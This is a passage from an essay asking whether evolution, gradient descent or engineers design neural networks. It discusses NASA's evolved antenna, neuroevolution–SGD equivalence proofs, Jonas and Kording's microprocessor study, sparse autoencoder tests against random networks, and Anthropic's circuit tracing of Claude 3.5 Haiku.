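| Signal at 40° to 80° from vertical | At least as strong as from an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions |
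| Power reflected back instead of sent | Less than about 1 percent |
| Power reflected when receiving | Less than 4 percent |
| Mass | Under 165 grams |
| Size | Must fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and 15 cm across |
| Signal at 0° to 40° (added later) | At least about a third as strong as from the ideal antenna |

The program described each antenna as a series of building instructions, such as adding a wire of a certain length or turning by a certain angle. It varied the instructions, simulated the resulting antennas and scored them. The first successful design had four identical arms. During its testing, the mission switched to a lower orbit, which added the last requirement in the table. Because of its symmetry, a four-armed antenna sends no signal straight up, so the engineers changed the program to evolve a single bent wire and changed how it scored designs. They had a new prototype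 within a month.

A contractor had already designed a conventional helical antenna for the mission. On a mock-up of the satellite, which carries two antennas, two helical antennas achieved 38 percent efficiency, one of each kind achieved 80 percent, and two evolved antennas achieved 93 percent. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helical one. Hornby, Lohn and Linden also used a second evolutionary algorithm, and they report that the best antennas from both algorithms outperformed the contractor's. These comparisons show that evolution can produce hardware good enough to fly. They don't show that it beats the best that human designers could do, because they come from the team that evolved the antennas and involve only one conventional design.

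### Random changes to one weight

Unlike gradient descent, the two programs didn't calculate a slope. They tried variations and built on those that scored well. But trying random variations and keeping the better ones can follow a slope without calculating it, as the one-weight network with the loss (w − 3)² shows.

Suppose a program starts at w = 0 and adds a small random number to w, equally likely to be positive or negative. If the loss falls, the program keeps the change, and otherwise it restores the old value. It rejects a small decrease, which moves w further from 3 and raises the loss, but keeps a small increase, which lowers the loss. The proposed changes have no preferred direction, but all the ones the program keeps move w toward 3, just as gradient descent does.

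If the random numbers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average move per attempt is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, counting each rejected change as zero. With σ = 0.1, w rises by about 0.04 per attempt and gets close to 3 after roughly 75 attempts.

The same thing happens with more weights. If the loss has slopes of −3 and −4 for two weights, it falls fastest when the weights rise in the ratio 3 to 4. Every random change has an equally likely mirror image on the other side of that direction. When the changes are small, a change and its mirror image affect the loss equally, so the program would keep both or neither, and their sideways parts cancel on average. The average move is therefore in the direction of steepest descent. With σ = 0.1, it is 0.024 for the first weight and 0.032 for the second.

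This procedure matches the direction of gradient descent's steps but not their size. Gradient descent takes smaller steps as the slope flattens, so with a learning rate of 0.1 it moves w by 0.6 at w = 0 and by 0.2 at w = 2. The random procedure moves w by about 0.04 on average at both points.

For the random procedure to slow down as well, the program must sometimes accept a change that raises the loss. One rule from physics accepts such a change with probability e^(−β × increase in loss), so a larger β means the program accepts fewer of them. Let β = 1, and let every attempt raise or lower w by 0.01. At w = 0, a decrease raises the loss by about 0.06, so the program rejects about 6 percent of decreases. At w = 2, it rejects about 2 percent. The program accepts every increase, so w drifts upward only because some decreases are rejected. The drift is about three times as fast at w = 0, where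 the slope is three times as steep.

### When selection and gradient descent coincide

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this relationship for networks of any architecture. They assumed very small random changes and averaged over many runs from the same starting weights. Under the rule that sometimes accepts a worse network, the average weights then change as follows:

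dw/dt = −(βσ²/2) × dL/dw

This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2. When the program never accepts a worse network, the weights still move on average in the direction of steepest descent, but at a speed that doesn't depend on how steep the slope is. The proof works for a single network that changes and sometimes reverts, without a population.

The random steps follow the gradient on average, but they make progress much more slowly than gradient descent. In the example with steps of 0.01, w drifts upward by only about 0.0003 per attempt, while each accepted step moves it by 0.01 in either direction. The drift outweighs this random movement only after more than a thousand attempts, and by then w has typically moved less than it does in the first step of gradient descent.

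In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) started from a model in population genetics instead of physics. In this model, selection is strong and mutations are rare, so each mutation either spreads through the population or disappears before another can interfere. The corresponding algorithm tries many random changes to the weights and keeps the best. They proved that as the number of candidates grows without limit, the result approaches, on average, a step of stochastic gradient descent. This is the usual form of gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small batch of examples. The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, its slope is not zero and the steps are very small.

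The theorem's assumption of unlimited candidates is demanding. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for how often a random change points roughly in the direction of steepest descent. By this formula, one change in three comes within 60° of that direction when there are two weights, but only about one in 20 million does when there are 100. They point out that a search can succeed with far fewer candidates, but it will then follow the slope less closely.

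Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, derives a wider range of training methods from evolutionary theory. The starting point is that biologists have long described selection as movement along a slope. One equation from the 1970s states that the average of a trait changes by

change in average trait = G × slope of log average fitness

where G is the amount of inherited variation in the population. G plays the same role as the step size η in gradient descent, because a more varied population gives selection more to work with and so moves further in a generation.

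Grimmer's derivation also has to account for chance, whose role two founders of population genetics disagreed about. Ronald Fisher saw evolution as the predictable response of a large population to selection, while Sewall Wright emphasized small groups that drift at random. Grimmer proves that the two descriptions are equivalent for asexual organisms if one adds the right amount of random noise to each small group. For a single trait, to a first approximation, the variance of the noise must equal the variance that mutation adds minus any increase in the group's own variance. With this noise, stochastic gradient descent and several more advanced methods become exact simulations of an evolving population. Adam, a widely used optimizer that carries over some of the movement from earlier steps, also needs a small change to its formula.

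Grimmer considers the result of Whitelam and colleagues mathematically sound but useless to biologists, because its acceptance rule comes from the physics of heat. This objection matters less for the question of design, because both derivations show that following a slope does not distinguish gradient descent from selection.

### What the equivalence leaves out

None of these proofs covers Thompson's circuit. Kucharavy and colleagues exclude algorithms that combine separately tested candidates, and most of Thompson's strings had two parents. Grimmer's proofs assume asexual reproduction for a similar reason. The proofs also apply only to changes that can be made arbitrarily small, but Thompson's strings were made of bits, and flipping one bit can connect or cut a wire, so a string's score has no gradient to follow. The theorems connect gradient descent to a simpler kind of selection than the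 one that produced the circuit, and a much simpler one than produced mammals.

They also take the loss as given. In nature, fitness depends on which organisms leave descendants, and nobody chose that criterion. Thompson chose the two tones, NASA's engineers chose the angles at which the antenna had to work, and the developers of a language model choose its objective and data. Two procedures can move through the possible weights in the same way even if a person set the goal of only one of them.

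Yudkowsky and Soares describe further differences in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that natural selection and gradient descent both adjust internal parts blindly to produce a required outward behavior. But natural selection can change a brain only through the genome, which they put at about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Each generation adds only a few bits of information, while gradient descent adjusts every weight directly on every batch of text. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up about a thousand times as much space as that genome.

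They think this difference in capacity affects what each process produces. A compact way for genes to make people look friendly is to make them actually friendly, whereas gradient descent can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns. They conclude that even an AI trained in a copy of our ancestors' environment would probably not acquire human friendship or honesty. The difference in capacity is well established, but this consequence is more speculative because biologists have no complete account of how friendship evolved.

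In another respect, natural selection is more flexible than gradient descent, because it can change how an organism builds itself, while gradient descent only sets the weights of an architecture that engineers have fixed. It is therefore harder to credit gradient descent with the whole network, but engineers did not write the mechanisms inside it either.

### Dennett and design without a designer

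The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that natural selection produces real design without a designer. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compared a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, which looks very similar. Gaudí had drawings and could explain his choices, whereas no termite has a plan of the mound. Dennett thought there were still good reasons for the mound's structure, and that biologists discover these reasons rather than invent them.

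On this view, Thompson's circuit contains real design. Each of the 32 cells is there for a reason, which Thompson could test by holding the cell's output constant, even though nobody had that reason in mind beforehand. The five frequencies in the addition network also count as design. But an evolved or trained object can also contain parts that don't, such as the 68 cells that Thompson could switch off without affecting the circuit.

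One objection is that a ball rolling downhill also follows a slope, and nobody credits gravity with design. Dennett could reply that the ball does not get better at anything on the way down, while gradient descent lowers a score that measures how well a network does a job and leaves behind parts that contribute to that job. The reply is good, but it shifts the emphasis from the procedure to what the score measures, and people choose the score used in training.

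van Oostendorp and D’Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, use another part of Dennett's book to argue that language models evolve instead of learning. Dennett distinguished creatures with behavior fixed by natural selection from those that learn through reward, those that test ideas in imagination and those that also use tools such as language. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, who are linguists, place the training of language models on the lowest level. They treat each step of gradient descent as a small mutation and the need to predict text as the pressure of selection.

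Their comparison is loose. The population they describe consists of all the settings the weights could have, but only one setting exists at a time, and it doesn't compete with others. A step of gradient descent is also less blind than a mutation, because the program calculates its direction in advance. Whitelam and colleagues' proof gives the comparison some support, since blind changes could follow the same path on average. But the proof doesn't show that training is evolution rather than learning, because the same mathematics could describe both.

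### Does design need a plan?

Someone who thinks of design as an activity will say Dennett's reasons are not enough. An architect has a goal and a plan, and both represent the building before it exists. Thompson describes human circuit design similarly. Engineers divide a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect one another, and repeat this at higher levels. They have to do this because nobody can calculate every electrical interaction on a chip at once. Thompson's evolutionary program didn't need these restrictions, so it could end up using cells that were not connected to anything.

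By this standard, the circuit has no designer. Thompson had a goal but no plan for reaching it, and the program had neither, only a score and a way of making changes.

Gradient descent comes slightly closer to having a plan, because the slope gives an estimate of how a change in a weight will affect the loss. At w = 0, a slope of −6 implies that raising w by 0.6 will lower the loss by 3.6, and the loss actually falls by 3.24. A program that tries random changes has no such estimate to use. But the estimate covers only the score, one step ahead, and includes nothing about curve detectors or trigonometry. Someone who always knew which screws on a machine to turn, and in which direction, but had no idea what the finished machine would look like, would be tuning it rather than designing it.

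The weakness of this standard is that human designers also do a lot of tuning. Linden and colleagues describe evolutionary algorithms as automating the cut-and-try method that antenna engineers already use. If trial and error rules out design, then many handmade antennas have no designer, or only a partial one. It seems better to treat having a plan as a matter of degree. Gaudí had a detailed plan, gradient descent has almost none, and AI systems can fall anywhere in between. A coding tool that first works out a method of addition and then writes weights to carry it out is designing a network in much the same way as a human engineer, even though gradient descent produced the tool.

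### Engineers who design with an optimizer

Another view treats the optimizer as a tool and the person using it as the designer. On this view, NASA's engineers designed the antenna with an evolutionary algorithm, just as an engineer might design a bridge with a calculator. Linden and colleagues support this view, writing that the engineer chooses the technique, its settings and the basic form of the antenna, and that the algorithm then searches the possibilities the engineer has defined.

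Their scoring formula shows how much work went into those choices. For the second antenna, it multiplied measures of reflected power, signal strength at each angle, and the evenness of the signal around the satellite. They set a separate target for each 5° step and, at a given frequency, penalized a shortfall at some angles up to 20 times as heavily as at others. They also ruled out branching wires, because their first antennas had been hard to build precisely enough.

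Thompson's scoring took skill too. In earlier experiments, a score that checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold had failed because it didn't reward small improvements. He also had to adjust the final formula so that circuits that just copied the input would score zero, because otherwise the population got stuck on them.

The comparison with a tool suits the antenna better than the circuit. The engineers had a simulator that modeled how a bent wire radiates, and they could check the winning shape against it. Thompson let the program exploit any physical effect on the chip, and it exploited one that he could not identify. A client who gives an architect a strict brief and rejects a dozen proposals is still not the architect. Likewise, someone who writes a good score has designed the test, and the more solutions would pass it, the more of the design is left to the optimizer.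 Many would pass for a language model, because the score does not specify the values of its hundreds of billions of weights.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes a clearer dividing line in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence). He distinguishes an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, from the inner algorithm it produces. He calls the outer algorithm the lead designer if it does the hard work of determining how the inner one operates, leaving people to wonder what the result is doing. If it only adjusts a few settings in a program that people wrote and understand, people are the lead designers.

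Byrnes argues that AGI will not come from an outer algorithm that acts as lead designer and produces a complete, self-sufficient intelligence. People studied birds and then engineered aircraft, without breeding flying machines by trial and error. They also wrote every successful learning algorithm themselves. Byrnes thinks automated design works best for algorithms that need little computing power but are too complicated for people to write, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles but take enormous computing power to run. Searching for one automatically would mean running such a program over and over, and the result would probably also run slowly, because nobody would understand it well enough to make it efficient.

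Byrnes therefore prefers a different biological comparison. He likens the code that engineers write to the genome, training to learning over a person's lifetime, and the trained network to the way an adult thinks. In this comparison, the engineers take the place of natural selection.

This is a good argument about who designs learning algorithms, but it does not make engineers the designers of learned mechanisms. By Byrnes's own test, gradient descent was the lead designer of the addition method, because the engineers had supplied no trigonometry and researchers had to work out afterward what the network was doing. He also concedes that GPT-3, the leading language model when he wrote, was a learning algorithm of sorts, because it could learn things from a text while processing it. He grants that an automated search produced this ability, but he did not think this kind of learning would be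 enough for AGI. Language models have since gone much further in that direction, which counts against his forecast, although he could reply that they are still not what he meant by AGI.

His comparison does give a reason not to call gradient descent a designer at all. If training is like learning over a lifetime, then a network's mechanisms are like an adult's habits. We don't usually say that anyone designed those, though we might give some credit to the people the adult learned from.

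### Credit for the people who wrote the data

A language model learns from text, much of which people wrote on purpose. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro call the training data the environment in which a model evolves, and they stress that this environment is the product of human thought and not a physical place. People don't normally credit an environment with design, and nobody calls water the designer of fish, although it shaped their bodies. Text is different because its authors had goals and followed rules, and a model can acquire those rules. For example, Python's creators made the rule that quotation marks must match, programmers obeyed it, and the small circuit in OpenAI's sparse model carries it out.

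In the one-weight network, whoever supplied the training example had the most influence on the final weight. If the correct output had been 5 instead of 3, gradient descent would have approached 5.

In larger networks, the data determine much less of the mechanism. Networks trained on the same addition problems ended up with different frequencies, and some used a different procedure. The data determined which answers were correct but not how a network should compute them. People who write training data can therefore claim some of the credit for what a model can do, but much less for its internal mechanisms.

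Most people who wrote the training data also had other purposes. The Amazon customers whose reviews led to the sentiment unit wanted to praise a hammock or complain about a package. Developers who write or select examples to change a model's behavior are more like designers than those customers were. When the K2 Team added a corrective stage against repetitive loops, it did not know which weights would change, but it had chosen the data for their effect on the model.

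## Taking apart a microprocessor with the methods of biology

Nobody has a plan of a trained network's mechanisms, so people who want to understand them have to work backward from the finished network, as engineers do with a competitor's product and biologists do with a cell. In this process, called reverse engineering, the investigator assumes that the parts do jobs and tries to find those jobs by watching the thing work and interfering with it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues' review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) breaks the work into three steps: dividing the thing into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals.

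Such methods are hard to judge on a brain or a language model, because nobody knows the right answer. Two well-known papers therefore apply biologists' methods to machines that people already understand, the first in a thought experiment and the second in a real one.

### A broken radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) imagines his fellow biologists trying to repair a transistor radio. They know only that the box is supposed to play music. They get a grant to buy many identical working radios, open them, and sort the hundred or so components into families by shape and color. Then they remove components one at a time, or shoot metal particles at the radios and see which ones stop playing.

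Someone finds a wire without which there is no music, and then learns that the wire matters because it connects a long extendable rod to everything else. The rod becomes the Most Important Component. A graduate student elsewhere finds that some radios play without the rod but need an object made of graphite, which becomes the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. (The objects are presumably antennas for different wavebands.)

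This research would help with a radio in which one part had visibly burned out. It would not help if several adjustable components were out of tune, because they look the same and have the same connections in a broken radio as in a working one. A trained repairman could fix that radio too, and Lazebnik thinks this is because of the language engineers use. A circuit diagram gives the value of every component in a standard notation, and it lets an engineer recognize an amplifier in an unfamiliar device. Biologists' diagrams mostly show a favorite protein with arrows to everything else.

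This diagnosis fits neural networks poorly. A network consists almost entirely of adjustable components, and the file of weights, together with the code, already gives the exact, quantitative description that Lazebnik wanted for cells. But nobody can identify a network's functional parts by reading that file, as an engineer can identify an amplifier in a radio's circuit diagram.

### Three games on a simulated chip

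Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a version of Lazebnik's experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. The Atari game console used a nearly identical version. A small team designed the chip, and computer science students learn how such chips work. Another group had removed the casing from several of these chips with hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulation based on these connections is accurate enough to run old video games.

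Jonas and Kording could read the state of every transistor at every moment and change any of those states. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviors of one animal. For each game, they simulated ten seconds of it starting up, with nobody playing.

Neuroscientists often study a piece of brain by finding out what an animal can't do without it. To do the same with the chip, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor after another to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling a transistor in this way made no difference in 1,565 cases. It stopped all three games in 1,560 cases, two games in 200, and just one game in 186. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

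The 186 transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add two numbers, and none is specific to Donkey Kong. Their effect on one game is therefore little evidence of what they do or whether another game would need them. In an animal, though, a cell that mattered for only one behavior would look like a cell for that behavior.

The other analyses had similar problems:

| Method | Result | What is true of the chip |
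|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several distinct types | There is one physical type, used in different places |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the picture | A few respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | None of the five published examples is directly related to brightness |
| Comparing the activity of 64 transistors | Pairs seem nearly independent, but the group is strongly coordinated, as in brains | The transistors interact in very simple ways |
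| Averaging activity over regions | Each region has its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | In Pitfall, the accumulator, which holds results, does not affect the registers, which store other numbers | It does affect them |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Some patterns match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | The match is real but reveals little about how the chip processes information |

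Few of these results are simply wrong, but they mislead because people easily mistake what a transistor's activity correlates with for the transistor's function. A textbook explains the chip in layers. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy, although Jonas and Kording had more complete data than any neuroscientist has had.

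Jonas and Kording arguably made the task too hard. A processor runs whatever program it receives, and Donkey Kong is in the game cartridge, so nobody should expect to find it among the chip's transistors. They partly agree, writing that disabling transistors would have revealed more if they had controlled the program, for example by having the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. A better theory would also have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one.

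The researchers who explained the modular addition network had both advantages. Their network only did addition, and trigonometry gave them a theory to test. Jonas and Kording mention a strict standard for understanding a system, which is to replace part of it with a synthetic substitute. The researchers also met this standard, by replacing the output of most neurons with simple formulas. A large language model is more like the chip, because what it does depends heavily on the text it receives.

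Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing too quickly from processors to brains, but other biologists have seen a resemblance between the experiment and their own situation. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on single-cell gene activity, says the field has plenty of data but still lacks a satisfying account of how genes regulate one another.

### Two watchmakers

Reverse engineering works best on systems with parts one can study more or less separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) called such systems nearly decomposable. Components within a part affect one another much more than they affect components elsewhere, so over a short time each part behaves almost as if it were alone.

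Simon thought that complex things in nature would usually be like this, and explained why with a parable. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 pieces. Customers keep telephoning, and when a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, combines ten of these into a larger unit, and combines ten larger units into a watch, for a total of 111 small assemblies.

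Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a call while either man is adding a piece. Hora finishes an assembly of ten without interruption about 90 percent of the time (0.99^10). Tempus finishes a watch about 43 times in a million (0.99^1000). The expected number of pieces that a watchmaker must add to complete an assembly of n pieces is

(0.99^−n − 1) / 0.01

This gives about 10.6 for each of Hora's assemblies, or roughly 1,200 for a watch, while Tempus needs about 2.3 million. Tempus therefore takes around 2,000 times as long (Simon's rougher estimate was 4,000). By the same reasoning, evolution should produce complex organisms much faster if they can form from simpler units that survive on their own.

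Human designers have to divide a machine into parts to keep it understandable, so a well-designed machine is nearly decomposable almost by necessity. Selection makes near-decomposability likely but doesn't guarantee it. Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, needed some cells that weren't connected to the rest of it.

Simon's argument gives no reason to expect gradient descent to produce separate parts. A half-trained network does not lose its progress when training stops, because engineers can save the weights and resume later. Gradient descent also changes all the weights together, and in an ordinary network each neuron can affect every neuron in the next layer. Any division into parts must come from somewhere else, such as the structure of the task or a penalty on large weights.

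Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its color. The first came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred pictures by choosing ones they liked for further mutation. Over the generations, the networks behind the pictures gained neurons and connections. The researchers trained the second network by gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull.

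Plotting the activity of any neuron in such a network across all pixels gives another picture, and these pictures show how each network builds up the skull. The bred network came close to a clean division into parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained one fractured and entangled because it splits a single concept among disconnected pieces and mixes things that should be independent. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a later study of such networks, reports that changing weights in the trained copies alters the picture incoherently.

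This evidence comes from very small networks, each of which draws one image. Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent itself, and expect evolution toward one fixed target to produce the same disorder. That would fit Simon's parable, because someone had to like every intermediate picture in Picbreeder enough to keep it, whereas only the final skull counted in training.

### Parts without jobs

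Even when a designed object is divided correctly, some of its parts may do nothing, like the idle layers in a compiled network. It is also easy to mistake a useful part for a useless one. For example, the 1,565 transistors that made no difference to the games may well be essential to other programs.

Selection tends to remove useless parts that harm an organism's chances of reproducing, but it can leave those that do little harm, and some traits spread by chance, as white patches may have done among the foxes. In gradient descent, a weight that does not affect the loss has a gradient of zero, so training leaves it at its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. A trained network can therefore contain structure unrelated to what it learned, and an investigator who assumes that every pattern has a purpose will try to explain that structure too.

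### The spandrels of San Marco

Many reverse engineers make a stronger assumption, that the whole thing is close to the best solution to some problem. Daniel Dennett defended this assumption in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He described engineers at Raytheon who take apart a device made by General Electric and ask why its wires are so heavy. They assume there was a good reason, and they use that assumption to decide what to look for. Dennett admitted that the assumption is often too strong, since engineers sometimes include pointless things, but he thought investigators had to start from it. He held that biologists reason the same way about organisms.

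Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had attacked this habit in a famous 1979 paper whose main example came from St. Mark's Basilica in Venice. The dome rests on round arches, and where two arches meet they leave a tapering triangular space, which Gould and Lewontin called a spandrel. They argued that these spaces are a by-product of putting a dome on arches and that artists made use of them afterward, although the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted places for them. They accused biologists of dividing organisms into traits, inventing a use for each, and replacing any story that failed with another of the same kind.

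Dennett replied that builders had other ways to fill the corners under a dome and probably chose this one because it provides good surfaces for mosaics. He also argued that one can't identify a by-product without first considering what a good design would have been. The second reply is stronger. It defends optimality as a way of finding questions, while Gould and Lewontin were mainly objecting to people who used it to answer them. An investigator can avoid that mistake by deciding beforehand what evidence would show that a trait has no use.

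Designers usually remove a product's worst faults, although most work under a deadline and cannot guarantee an optimal result. Natural selection favors whatever does better than the available alternatives, even though it may be far from the best possible. Gradient descent also improves on what is there, but interpretability researchers have one advantage over biologists, who have to guess what a trait is good for. The loss is written down, so researchers know exactly which score training was lowering.

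But knowing the score doesn't mean the network is close to the best one. Parts of the modular addition network made its predictions worse. Even a network that does very well on its training data can handle a task in a way no engineer would choose, as OpenAI's sparse model did when it averaged brackets instead of counting them. Someone who assumed the model counted brackets correctly would have missed this. The assumption could have helped if they had used it as Dennett recommends, because they would have asked why the model failed on the first long list it got wrong.

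### A control with random weights

Jonas and Kording's methods gave misleading results when the chip ran games, which people could tell only because they knew the chip's design. Nobody knows the design of a large language model, but researchers can also apply their own methods to an untrained network. If the results look the same as those from the trained model, they can't be evidence of a learned mechanism.

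Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with a popular tool called a sparse autoencoder. Single neurons make poor units of explanation, because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to find these directions. It approximates the activity x of a layer as a sum:

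x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, and each z, called a latent, is how strongly that direction is present. Training the autoencoder makes the sum close to x while keeping nearly all the latents at zero. Heap and colleagues used 64 times as many latents as there were numbers in x and allowed only 32 to be nonzero at once.

Because no one can examine so many latents by hand, researchers have a language model do it. The model reads passages in which a latent is highly active and writes an explanation, such as "phrases about economic development." It then gets new passages with certain words marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marks show where the latent was active. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect judgment scores 1.

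Heap and colleagues tested language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and spread of each group of weights
- the same, but with the trained weights that turn tokens into numbers and back left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received new random numbers for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

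They scored 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three random ones overlapped, while the control scored near 0.5. The scores were therefore high whenever a word looked the same each time it appeared, whether or not the model had learned anything.

A random network still represents different words differently, and a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe. In one randomized model, a latent responded to "Stark" in the names of a town, a lighting company and the comic-book character Tony Stark. The language model wrongly described this latent as responding to people or organizations with authority.

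A different measure did separate the trained model from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each token's share of the activity. A latent that responds to only one token gets 0, and one that responds equally to eight gets 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained model, which suggests more abstract concepts, but stayed low in the random models.

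The study covers one family of models, and Heap and colleagues say it does not show that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. The gap between trained and random versions was larger in small models, and earlier researchers had found clear differences in one-layer language models and in networks trained on chess. But the study does show that a high average score does not prove that someone has found learned mechanisms.

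A similar score can still be useful for other comparisons. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), single neurons in an ordinary network scored 0.565, hardly better than guessing, while neurons in a network trained so that few are active at once scored 0.866. An ordinary network as wide as the sparse one scored 0.667, so the extra width explains only part of the difference. Given Heap and colleagues' result, the score for an untrained sparse network would also be useful.

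### What complete access doesn't provide

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah lists reasons his work is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as he likes, whereas a neuroscientist can record only some neurons and show an animal a limited number of stimuli. He also knows every connection and its exact strength. Experiments on a network are quick and have no recording noise, and researchers can repeat them exactly on a fresh copy.

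These are large advantages, but Jonas and Kording had nearly all of them. Their chip was deterministic, they knew its complete wiring, and they could alter any transistor. With complete access, researchers can collect as much data as they want, but it is still hard to know what to look for in it. Neuroscience has had a milder form of this problem. Ba (2025) writes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that recording from brains has improved greatly over a decade, while a theory connecting neural activity to intelligent behavior remains elusive.

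Sharkey and colleagues largely accept this criticism of their own field. They write that neurons, attention heads and layers are not the natural parts of a network, and that sparse autoencoders are an imperfect substitute. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with the approximation from an autoencoder with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Autoencoders also describe a network's activity rather than the mechanisms that transform it. Sharkey and colleagues propose improving the methods, testing them on networks with known mechanisms, such as compiled ones, and training networks that are easier to take apart.

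Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. In the more realistic of two setups, the autoencoders accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the data. But three of the four designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, mainly the most common ones, and the fourth found 43 percent.

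They then used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones, in which they had fixed some parts at random values or kept them close to those values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. On a test of whether one can use latents to change specific facts in a model's output, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The least restricted version could turn each direction up to 37 degrees from its random start, so it did learn something. Even so, restricting what the autoencoders could learn barely changed their scores on the usual tests.

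### Is there one correct way to divide a network?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether researchers should look for the true parts of a network at all. Philosophers of science have long pointed out that mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a single event in an account of a brain circuit, but it can itself be explained by channels that open and close in the cell's membrane. Neither account is the real one, and which is more useful depends on what someone wants to explain or change.

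When researchers give an autoencoder more latents, one latent often splits into several narrower ones. This looks like a failure if a network has only one correct set of parts, but not if it can be described at both coarse and fine levels, as a brain can. Williams and colleagues would judge a way of dividing a network into parts by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behavior and intervene.

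Their view is persuasive about levels of detail, but usefulness may be too weak a test. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random directions worked as well as learned ones for changing facts. For someone who cared only about making such changes, both ways of dividing the network into parts would be equally good. Explaining what a network learned requires more, including evidence that training produced those parts.

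Williams and colleagues also distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in a network's activity, from its content, which is what it stands for. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both. Williams and colleagues adopt a philosophical account on which a vehicle represents something only if its function is to carry information about that thing and so guide what the system does.

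This distinction has changed how people do experiments. Some researchers found they could tell from a language model's activity whether a statement was true, and described this as finding the model's beliefs. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Interpretability researchers then altered the relevant activity to see whether the model's answers changed.

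The "Stark" latent fails the same requirement. An autoencoder can extract information about the word from the randomized network, but the network predicts text very badly, and neither training nor a designer gave the latent's direction a function. There is therefore no good reason to say that it represents anything.

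## A company that studies its own language model

Jonas and Kording had no part in designing the processor they studied, but some of the companies that train language models also employ researchers to find out how the models work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated Claude 3.5 Haiku, which their employer, Anthropic, had trained and was selling at the time. They had all the model's weights and worked for the same company as the people who trained it, but they still described their goal as reverse engineering and compared the work to biology.

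### A more readable copy of the model

Most of Claude's neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers did not try to explain them one by one. They trained a second network, the replacement model, to do the neurons' work with 30 million units called features. Like the latents of a sparse autoencoder, most features are inactive at any moment, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the replacement model also approximates what the neurons do with their input, so researchers can follow a calculation from one feature to the next.

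The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, develops the method on a smaller model. For each prompt, the researchers record which features are active and calculate how much each one affects later features and the output:

influence of A on B = activity of A × strength of the connection from A to B

To make an attribution graph, the company's researchers draw the features as points and the influences as arrows, delete the weak arrows, and group features with similar meanings by hand. Some points, called error nodes, stand for whatever the replacement model got wrong on that prompt, and nobody can interpret them.

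The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in Claude and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. They finish labeling and grouping the features before they see the results.

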